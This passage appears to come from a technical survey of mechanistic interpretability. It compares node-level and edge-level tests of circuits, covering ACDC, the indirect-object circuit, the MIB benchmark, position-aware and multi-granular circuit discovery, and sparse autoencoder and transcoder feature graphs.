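The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers includes a test of this kind on a similar task, in which a model has to close a list in Python code with one bracket or two. In the circuit the researchers found, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head makes the model output two brackets if the average is high enough. They predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would lower the average and make the model use one. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. The researchers concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

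## Testing nodes or testing edges

Redwood's researchers wrote their hypotheses about the parenthesis checker by hand. For language models, researchers often use a search program that takes a graph of the network and returns the edges that seem to matter for a behaviour. Many studies have then tested circuits stated as edges by keeping or replacing whole nodes, though it seems they should replace all the edges outside the circuit instead. This choice can change the score a great deal.

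### How ACDC prunes a graph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network into nodes, and then remove connections, checking the output as they go. The paper's program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step, so it can find only circuits within the graph the researcher has chosen.

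All components share the residual stream, so an edge runs from each one to every later one. To remove the edge from $u$ to $v$, ACDC replaces $u$'s term in $v$'s input with the value $u$ has on the counterfactual input. Every other component still receives $u$'s current value.

ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn. It measures how far the output probabilities are from the original network's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $G$ is the network, $H$ is what remains of the graph and $e$ is the edge on trial, ACDC deletes $e$ for good when

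$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets.

A graph with five edges is enough to follow the procedure. Let $a = 2x$, $b = x + a$ and $y = a + b$. On the reference input 1, the output is 5. On the counterfactual input 4, $a$ is 8, $b$ is 12 and the output is 20. With the absolute difference in place of the KL divergence and a threshold of 4, ACDC makes these decisions:

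| Edge on trial | Output without it | Difference from 5 | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b \to y$ | 14 | 9 | 9 | Keep |
| $a \to y$ | 11 | 6 | 6 | Keep |
| $a \to b$ | 11 | 6 | 6 | Keep |
| $x \to b$ | 8 | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| $x \to a$ | 20 | 15 | 12 | Keep |

The circuit has four edges and outputs 8. The threshold limits the rise from each removal but not the total rise. With a threshold of 7, ACDC would remove $a \to y$, $a \to b$ and $x \to b$, for rises of 6, 6 and 3. It would then remove $x \to a$, which would no longer affect the output. Only $b \to y$ would remain, and the output would be 20, the same as if the researcher had swapped the whole input.

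On GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit researchers had already found by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. The results depended heavily on the threshold and the metric, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. It also tended to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely.

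### One circuit under two tests

An edge-level evaluation of the four-edge circuit keeps its edges and gives $x \to b$ its counterfactual value. The output is 8, so the circuit explains 80% of the total effect of 15.

A source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node where at least one circuit edge starts. The circuit contains $x \to a$, so the evaluation also keeps $x \to b$, which ACDC removed. The test now keeps all five edges and replaces nothing. The output is 5 and the score is 100%, and the score would be 100% whatever $b$ did with $x$.

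Inferring edges from important nodes causes a similar problem. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that score nodes, and turned each method's scores into a circuit by including every edge between two important nodes. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out that such a circuit cannot leave out a useless edge between two useful nodes. If $b$ were equal to $x$ in the example, both $a$ and $b$ would still matter for the output, and the circuit would include $a \to b$ even though $a$ would have no effect on $b$.

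### The indirect object identification circuit

The results of several experiments in earlier sections were compared with a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found by hand in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit names the recipient of a gift, a task they called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

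Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this on to "name mover" heads, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy the name to the output. The remaining groups include backup heads for the name movers and heads that make the right answer less likely.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by tracing connections. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on backwards. The resulting circuit describes which heads feed into which others. But for the overall test they replaced nodes, where a node was one head at one token position. They kept the 1.1% of nodes that were in the circuit and set the rest to their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, but did not ablate the MLPs.

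Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before it converts scores into probabilities. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers did not treat this result as conclusive, because they also reported that the circuit failed their most demanding tests.

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders repeated the evaluation with small changes in method. They counted six choices that a researcher makes in such a test, including the granularity, the replacement values and whether to replace nodes or edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all six choices the same way.

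Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Using values from a single other sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, though for edges the drop was not statistically significant. Ignoring the circuit's token positions, so that a head was in the circuit at every position or at none, also lowered the scores. The version that tests both edges and positions is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, because their circuit specifies both, and its median score was well above 100%.

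A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favor of the right name is larger in the circuit than in the full model. An edge test replaces more than a node test but can still give a higher score, possibly because some of the extra edges carry signals that reduce the logit difference. A circuit that scores 130% is no better an account of how GPT-2 small arrives at its answer than one that scores 70%.

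The result even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher figures on the real prompts. Percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands, so a good average partly reflected errors that cancelled out.

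Miller and colleagues then asked whether there is a correct circuit to find. They used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. As with the constant part of a head's output, only zero ablation removes this information, so the edge seems essential when its value is set to zero and unnecessary when its value is resampled. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampled values but counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, so all three of their methods appeared to fail. With the edge left out of the reference circuit, all three succeeded perfectly.

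Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit is best only relative to a dataset, a metric and an ablation method. They do consider it settled that researchers who state a circuit as edges should test edges, and that those who specify token positions should test at those positions.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed more clearly how much an edge test can change the conclusions. Alireza Bayat Makou and three co-authors asked whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words when the task stays the same.

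In the copying task, each sequence has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a sequence come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the model's training data. A fifth condition draws from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The counterfactual input replaces the repeated five words with other random words, so there is nothing to copy.

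They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used three independent datasets for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The graphs had one node per head and one per MLP. The smallest model has six layers of nine components each, and its graph has 1,324 edges. The two largest graphs have 80,581 edges each. On average, ACDC kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest.

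Two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared only slightly more of their edges than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, shared edges averaged 38.5% of all the edges in either circuit within a band and 36.6% between bands. Most of the variation came from running the search again. Two other results had made the circuits seem specialised at first. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones.

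The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4b, adding these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

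The paper doesn't make clear which edges were added to the core. It defines band-specific edges as those that appear in only one condition. But the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the complete circuits, and another analysis in the paper finds that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The additions therefore seem to have included every edge in a band's circuit outside the core. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because one band's complete circuit works nearly as well on the other bands, which is still evidence against separate mechanisms.

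A looser core, made up of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, supports the same conclusion. It closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one band show why the strict core performs so poorly. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the others' test data as on its own. When several routes can carry the same information, ACDC keeps one and deletes another, and small differences in the data can determine which. Méloux and colleagues found many equally good explanations in toy networks, and the same thing happens here in language models.

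The researchers also swapped activations between bands, without using the circuits. When they replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another band, the four larger models gave that sequence's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band succeeded no more often.

To check whether these tests could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules clearly used different parts. In all six, circuits for one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore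 detect at least some specialisation, though a split between attention and MLPs is much easier to detect than two routes through neighbouring heads.

A circuit's own band still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The paper attributes this to resample ablation, because the advantage disappeared when zeros replaced the missing values. That is weak evidence in the case of the three larger models, which could hardly do the task with zeros.

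In a second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Another 75 circuits also transferred well between bands, but the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

### Where the 85 points come from

In the same study, source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by between 22 percentage points, in the smallest model, and 85, in the largest. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was about 12% when the test kept only the core's own edges and about 97% when it kept every outgoing edge of the core's source nodes.

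The number of edges explains much of this. A first-layer head in Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 391 components in later layers and one to the output. If the circuit contains only one of these edges, a source-level test also restores the other 391, so an incomplete circuit can pass.

The figure of 85 points applies to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The complete circuits had an average edge-level accuracy of 88% in Pythia-1.4b and 92–96% in the three middle models, so source-level evaluation could have raised their scores by at most 12 points. The choice of test may therefore make little difference to the score of a good circuit. The choice matters most when a researcher needs to know whether a circuit is good, or whether two circuits do the same thing. Source-level evaluation would have made the strict core look nearly sufficient and hidden that it lacks most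 of the connections it needs.

The study did not test for finer specialisation. ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions, so the transfer test could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The study also did not examine features inside a head or an MLP. Both tasks are simple, and all five language models come from one family.

### Comparing circuits with different nodes

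A list of heads and a list of edges have no common unit of size, which makes it hard to say which is the more economical explanation. The benchmark *MIB* converts everything into edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as the same part of each edge. If $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, the size of the circuit is

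$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

In the five-edge example, including node $a$ costs two edges, or 40% of the graph, and including half of its neurons costs 20%. ("Neuron" here means one entry of any activation vector.)

The benchmark then takes circuits of increasing size from each method and calculates the proportion of the full model's logit difference that each circuit recovers. The performance measure is the area under the curve of this proportion against circuit size, and it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The distance measure is the area between the curve and 1, which is zero when circuits of every size behave like the full model. The table compares a leading method for scoring edges, a form of edge attribution patching, with its counterpart for nodes. The distances come from *MIB*, and the performance figures come from *Findings of the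 BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark.

| Task and model | Distance, edges | Distance, nodes | Performance, edges | Performance, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
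| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Edges have the smaller distance in every row. *MIB* explains that each node adds so many edges to a circuit that node circuits can't be as sparse. The difference is partly due to measuring circuit size in edges, because a method that can only add edges in groups will do worse when the benchmark counts each one.

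Nodes nevertheless had the highest performance of any method on both multiple-choice tasks. A performance of 1.87 means that the circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, so the method succeeded at finding helpful components rather than at reproducing the model. The test set for this task also has only 50 questions. The performance and distance figures can't come from the same series of circuits, since an average recovery of 1.87 would put the distance at at least 0.87. A method's ranking therefore depends on both its scores and how researchers turn them into a circuit.

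In the competition, three teams entered methods that score edges or paths. Averaging the scores of several methods raised performance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. It reached distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on most tasks, but the distance was 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama 3.1.

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in area are weak evidence about small circuits. Both areas are measured over the proportion of edges kept, from 0 to 1, so circuits with under 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the scale. A method could fail completely in that range and its area would drop by only about 0.01. The circuit ACDC found for comparing years falls in that range, with 68 edges, or about 0.2% of the graph.

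Barez and colleagues add that such recovery scores are hard to interpret when they fall outside the range 0 to 1, and they point to a bounded alternative from 2026. They also note that circuits are still hard to compare across node types (modules, neurons and learned features), because each type needs checks that the others don't.

### What an edge test costs

Searching through edges takes a lot of compute. ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tries. In Pythia-1.4b that means 80,581 trials, compared with 409 if the researcher tried one source node at a time. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. *MIB* could test each edge exactly only on the two smallest of its four language models.

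Edge attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating every edge's effect at once. Write $M$ for the metric and $h_v$ for the input to node $v$. The estimate for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$s_{u \to v} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v} \cdot \left(u(x_r) - u(x_c)\right)$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. But it treats the network as linear and scores each edge as if all the others were intact. In the four larger models of the copying study, a refined version of the method recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% with the same number of edges. The method may keep an edge but drop its neighbours, so that the edge leads nowhere.

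Testing a finished circuit takes much less compute than searching for one. One run on each input is enough, as in path patching with a single counterfactual input. Memory use goes up because each component needs its own version of the residual stream, but the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of edges. Saving compute can therefore justify a coarse search, but it is a poor reason to test a list of edges as a list of nodes.

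A node test is enough when the claim is about nodes. If researchers say only that 26 heads can do a task without the others, it is enough to replace the other heads and leave the connections among the 26 intact. A node test is also enough for narrowing down which components to study or removing unneeded heads from a model. An edge test would add a claim about connections that the researchers haven't made. It also puts the network in a more unusual state, because one component receives a head's output for the reference input while another receives the same head's output for the counterfactual. A low score may partly reflect that mixture.

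Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting edge-level results first and treating source-level results as an upper bound. The upper bound fits their accuracy figures but doesn't hold in general. On the indirect-object circuit, replacing edges gave higher scores than replacing nodes, because removing a connection can raise the logit difference. A node-level score alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether the edge-level score would be higher or lower.

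## Token positions, neurons and learned features as nodes

Most of the circuits in these edge tests had one node for each attention head and one for each MLP, and ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once. With a graph like this, researchers can't state that a head matters at one token position but not another, or that an MLP matters only because of a few of its neurons. They have built finer graphs for both kinds of claim. They have also replaced neurons with features learned by a second network, and they choose how many features it learns.

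### One node per token position

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives every head and every MLP a separate node at each token position. Within a position, edges run from earlier components to later ones as before. Extra edges connect a head's keys and values at one position to its output at a later position, since attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For the task of naming a gift's recipient, GPT-2 small's graph has about 593,000 edges on average, compared with about 32,000 in the graph that ACDC searched.

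They score the edges with a version of edge attribution patching. For an edge between positions, they replace one key, value or query vector and recompute the head's output exactly. Only the effect of that output on the rest of the network is a linear estimate. When the edge carries a value from position $t'$ to position $t$, the head's output changes by

$$z^*_t - z_t = A_{t,t'}\, W_O\left(v_{t'}(x_c) - v_{t'}(x_r)\right)$$

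and the edge's score is this change multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to $z_t$. An edge from a word that the head barely attends to therefore gets a low score, however different the two values are.

Methods that ignore positions usually add up an edge's scores over all of them, which can misrank edges in two ways. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 at both. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other also ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, although the first edge has the largest effect at any single position.

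Both errors occur in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges in GPT-2 small on the gift task twice, once letting scores at different positions cancel and once without cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their edges, whereas lists made the same way from different parts of the data differed in 3.9%. Replacing the sum of absolute scores with the largest score at any position changed 17.5% of the list, compared with 3.6% for the same kind of control.

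### Lining up prompts of different lengths

A position-aware search has to average scores over many prompts, so it needs a way to match positions across them. This is easy if every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. But "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and a similar sentence about the Black Plague have different lengths, so the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of the other.

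Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that covers the whole prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span for the subject. The search then uses an abstract graph with one position per span. If $f_x(e)$ is the set of real edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to the abstract edge $e$, and $g_x$ gives their scores, the abstract edge's score over a dataset $D$ is

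$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Testing the circuit on a particular prompt involves converting each abstract edge back into all the real edges it stands for. A span is therefore a single node that merges the token positions inside it. The inner sum adds positive and negative scores, so effects can still cancel inside a long span, as they did across the whole prompt.

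They tested GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B on two tasks each, with one task in common. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to measure how often the circuit's next token matched the full model's. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored positions. For completing a range of years, the position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

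Some of this gain follows directly from the finer graph. A circuit that ignores positions must include an edge at every position or at none. Prompts in the year task have twelve positions, so if an edge is needed at only one, the circuit must also include it at the other eleven. The comparison is still fair, because a hypothesis that doesn't distinguish positions implies that the edge matters at all twelve.

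The choice of spans affects the result too. Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others from sample prompts. On the year task, Claude's first schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits found with Claude's schema did worse than those found with the human schema, but larger ones did better. When Claude also received a list of the tokens with the most influence on the model's answer, it separated the digits, and its circuits did about as well as those found with the human schema. For the gift task in Llama 3 8B, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human one, which came from research on GPT-2 small.

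There is no agreed standard for a good schema, and all the prompts in a dataset must have their spans in the same order. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" therefore need separate datasets and circuits, unless the schema puts both names in one span. That would hide the difference between the giver and the recipient.

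### Neurons, heads and layers in one search

Searching edge by edge becomes impractical at the level of neurons. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, with about 2.4 million edges between them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) instead searches over nodes at several levels at once: whole attention layers, whole MLPs, attention heads and individual neurons.

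Each node $i$ has a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two values:

$$h'_i = m_i h_i + (1 - m_i)\, h_i(x_c)$$

Here $h_i$ is what the node computes from its current inputs, and $h_i(x_c)$ is its value on the counterfactual input. A mask of 1 leaves the node alone, and a mask of 0 replaces its value completely. The values in between let gradient descent adjust all 55,465 masks in one training run. The training loss has a term for faithfulness and a penalty for every mask that stays open:

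$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) + \sum_{g} \lambda_g s_g$$

where $G$ is the full model's output distribution, $H$ is the masked model's, and $s_g$ is roughly the share of masks still open at level $g$. After training, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1. If a larger unit is closed, they also close everything inside it.

They applied the method to GPT-2 small on the gift task, a task with years, and a task in which the model completes "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with a pronoun:

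| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | MLPs kept, of 12 | Hidden neurons removed inside the kept MLPs | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a gift | 21 | 12 | 33% | 0.61 |
| Pronoun | 37 | 3 | 86% | 0.49 |
| Later year | 28 | 5 | 70% | 0.006 |

A search with one node per MLP would have had to include every neuron in the pronoun circuit's three MLPs. Yet replacing 86% of those neurons, along with everything else outside the circuit, reduced the model's preference for the correct pronoun only from 2.620 to 2.615 logits.

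Haider and colleagues' circuits are less faithful by other measures. They had the lowest KL divergence only on the year task. On the gift task, a method that prunes edges had a divergence of 0.36, though it kept 41 heads. On the pronoun task, edge attribution patching reached 0.15 with 106 heads. On the gift and pronoun tasks, Haider and colleagues' circuits preserved the preference between the two candidate answers much better than the rest of the output.

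The penalties also affect the level at which a circuit looks sparse. Haider and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 for hidden neurons, 3 for heads and 0.1 for whole MLPs, so closing all the hidden-neuron masks reduces the penalty by up to 5, while closing all the whole-MLP masks reduces it by at most 0.1. They chose the small values to avoid removing large units too readily, and used the same settings for all three tasks. Different settings might give fewer MLPs with more neurons in each, so the finding that the gift task needs all twelve MLPs partly results from this choice.

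The number of "attention neurons" that remain after pruning may also depend on how the network is stored. A layer never keeps more than 64 of them per remaining head, which suggests that they are the 64 entries of each head's internal vector. The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, and changing them could change how many of these neurons are necessary without changing what the network computes. The counts for hidden MLP neurons don't have this problem.

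In the gift circuit, 11 of the 21 heads are in the first layer and the other ten are in the last three. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, most of the heads that detect the repeated name and pass the information on are in the second to ninth layers, where the gift circuit has none. The counterfactual prompts may explain the difference. If they repeat a name in the same place as the reference prompts, those heads carry much the same information about position on both, so replacing their values has little effect.

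Haider and colleagues' method also recovers no edges, so it can identify 1,333 hidden neurons for the pronoun task but not which of them pass information to which others.

### Features that a second network learns

Even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i(h)$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. With $d_i$ for the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $\varepsilon$ for the part the autoencoder misses,

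$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(h)$$

This equation again separates a prediction from an error, and it also divides the prediction into features. It is exact for any autoencoder, however poor, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the prediction leaves out. The number of features, or dictionary size, is a setting, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it is not an estimate of how many features the model really has.

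Feature graphs are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its circuit experiments with autoencoder features as nodes, using one dictionary after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 425,984 features. Only features whose activation differs between the reference and counterfactual inputs can score above zero, which leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but the path from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next may still run through an MLP full of polysemantic neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again using many features that are mostly inactive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from a single layer's residual stream and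 helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How an attribution graph is built

The 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts when the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate corrected model for each prompt by adding back the reconstruction errors and fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

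This makes the attribution graph a rewrite of the network for one input rather than for every input. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. Because attention is fixed and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs, the connections between features are linear. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the linear paths from $s$ to target $t$, then

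$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad \text{input to } t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to the target. If an error node contributes 1 more, the target's input is 4, and a quarter of it has no explanation. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with erratic capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from.

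Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends where it does. The graph shows only what the head moves from one position to another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The intervention tests usually fixed the attention patterns as well, so they could not reveal this omission. Kamath and colleagues later added the query and key interactions.

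A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output. One measure of the pruned graph is its completeness score, the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from errors or removed nodes. For a prompt that ends in an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, keeps at most the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

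Allowing a feature to write to many layers also changes the paths in a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the graph with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of its computation.

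### Grouping features by hand

The smaller graphs still have several nodes for what seems to be one idea. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered here, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged them by hand into a "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

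A supernode is safe to use if its members affect the rest of the graph in the same way. The researchers looked for groups of features whose later effects have the same sign, but they chose the groups for one prompt at a time, so two "digital" features that are interchangeable in an acronym may not be in a sentence about digital watches.

Their interventions show that the groups have some causal meaning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, while features for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are coarse, since they usually change a whole group at once, check only the direction of the effects, and intervene at whichever layer gives the largest effect. In principle, the graphs make much more precise predictions, which cover the effect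 of every feature on every other.

A broader check compared the effects of the same interventions in the corrected and original models. One layer after an intervention, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew quickly over later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged most, and they diverged more with larger dictionaries.

### Features that split as the dictionary grows

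In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether large enough dictionaries always contain the same basic features. If they did, dictionary size would matter only for completeness. The researchers call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

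One method moves a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice. The results show that small dictionaries are incomplete. In a dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of those 657 was a feature for the phrase "make sure".

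Other features in the larger dictionaries are finer versions of ones in the smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They also found features in the larger dictionaries that each resembled several features in the smaller ones, as if the larger dictionary had combined them.

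The training objective encourages features that combine properties, such as colour and shape. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the penalty on active features favours the one with nine, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

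To see whether real features were combinations of simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 units. The units for the Einstein feature included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a feature's units, picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

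This is good evidence that the features are not atomic, but the breakdown is incomplete, since the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein feature may well contain something specific to Einstein that no combination of broader units captures.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no feature turns on only while another is active. Separate features for "New York" and "city" would violate this condition, since New York is always a city. Fewer features are active if "New York" includes what "city" contributes and "city" stays off for New York. Researchers call this absorption, and it produces features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Dorrell explains splitting, absorption and several other oddities as consequences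 of the dictionary's objective, so finding them is not by itself evidence about the model. Real autoencoders satisfied the conditions on their own training data but violated them more often as the test data became less similar to it.

### What dictionary size does to a circuit

Feature splitting changes which nodes a circuit contains. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. The prompts therefore seem to use different circuits when each feature is a node, but they may all use the same circuit if the researcher groups the features into one "say during" node. Features became less general as the transcoder grew, but a smaller transcoder would leave more of the computation in the error nodes.

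The same trade-off appears in the eight GPT-2 dictionaries. With mean ablation as the baseline, the smallest dictionary recovered 87.6% of the loss and the largest recovered 97.0%. With zero ablation, they recovered 91.5% and 98.0%, so a larger dictionary appears to help less.

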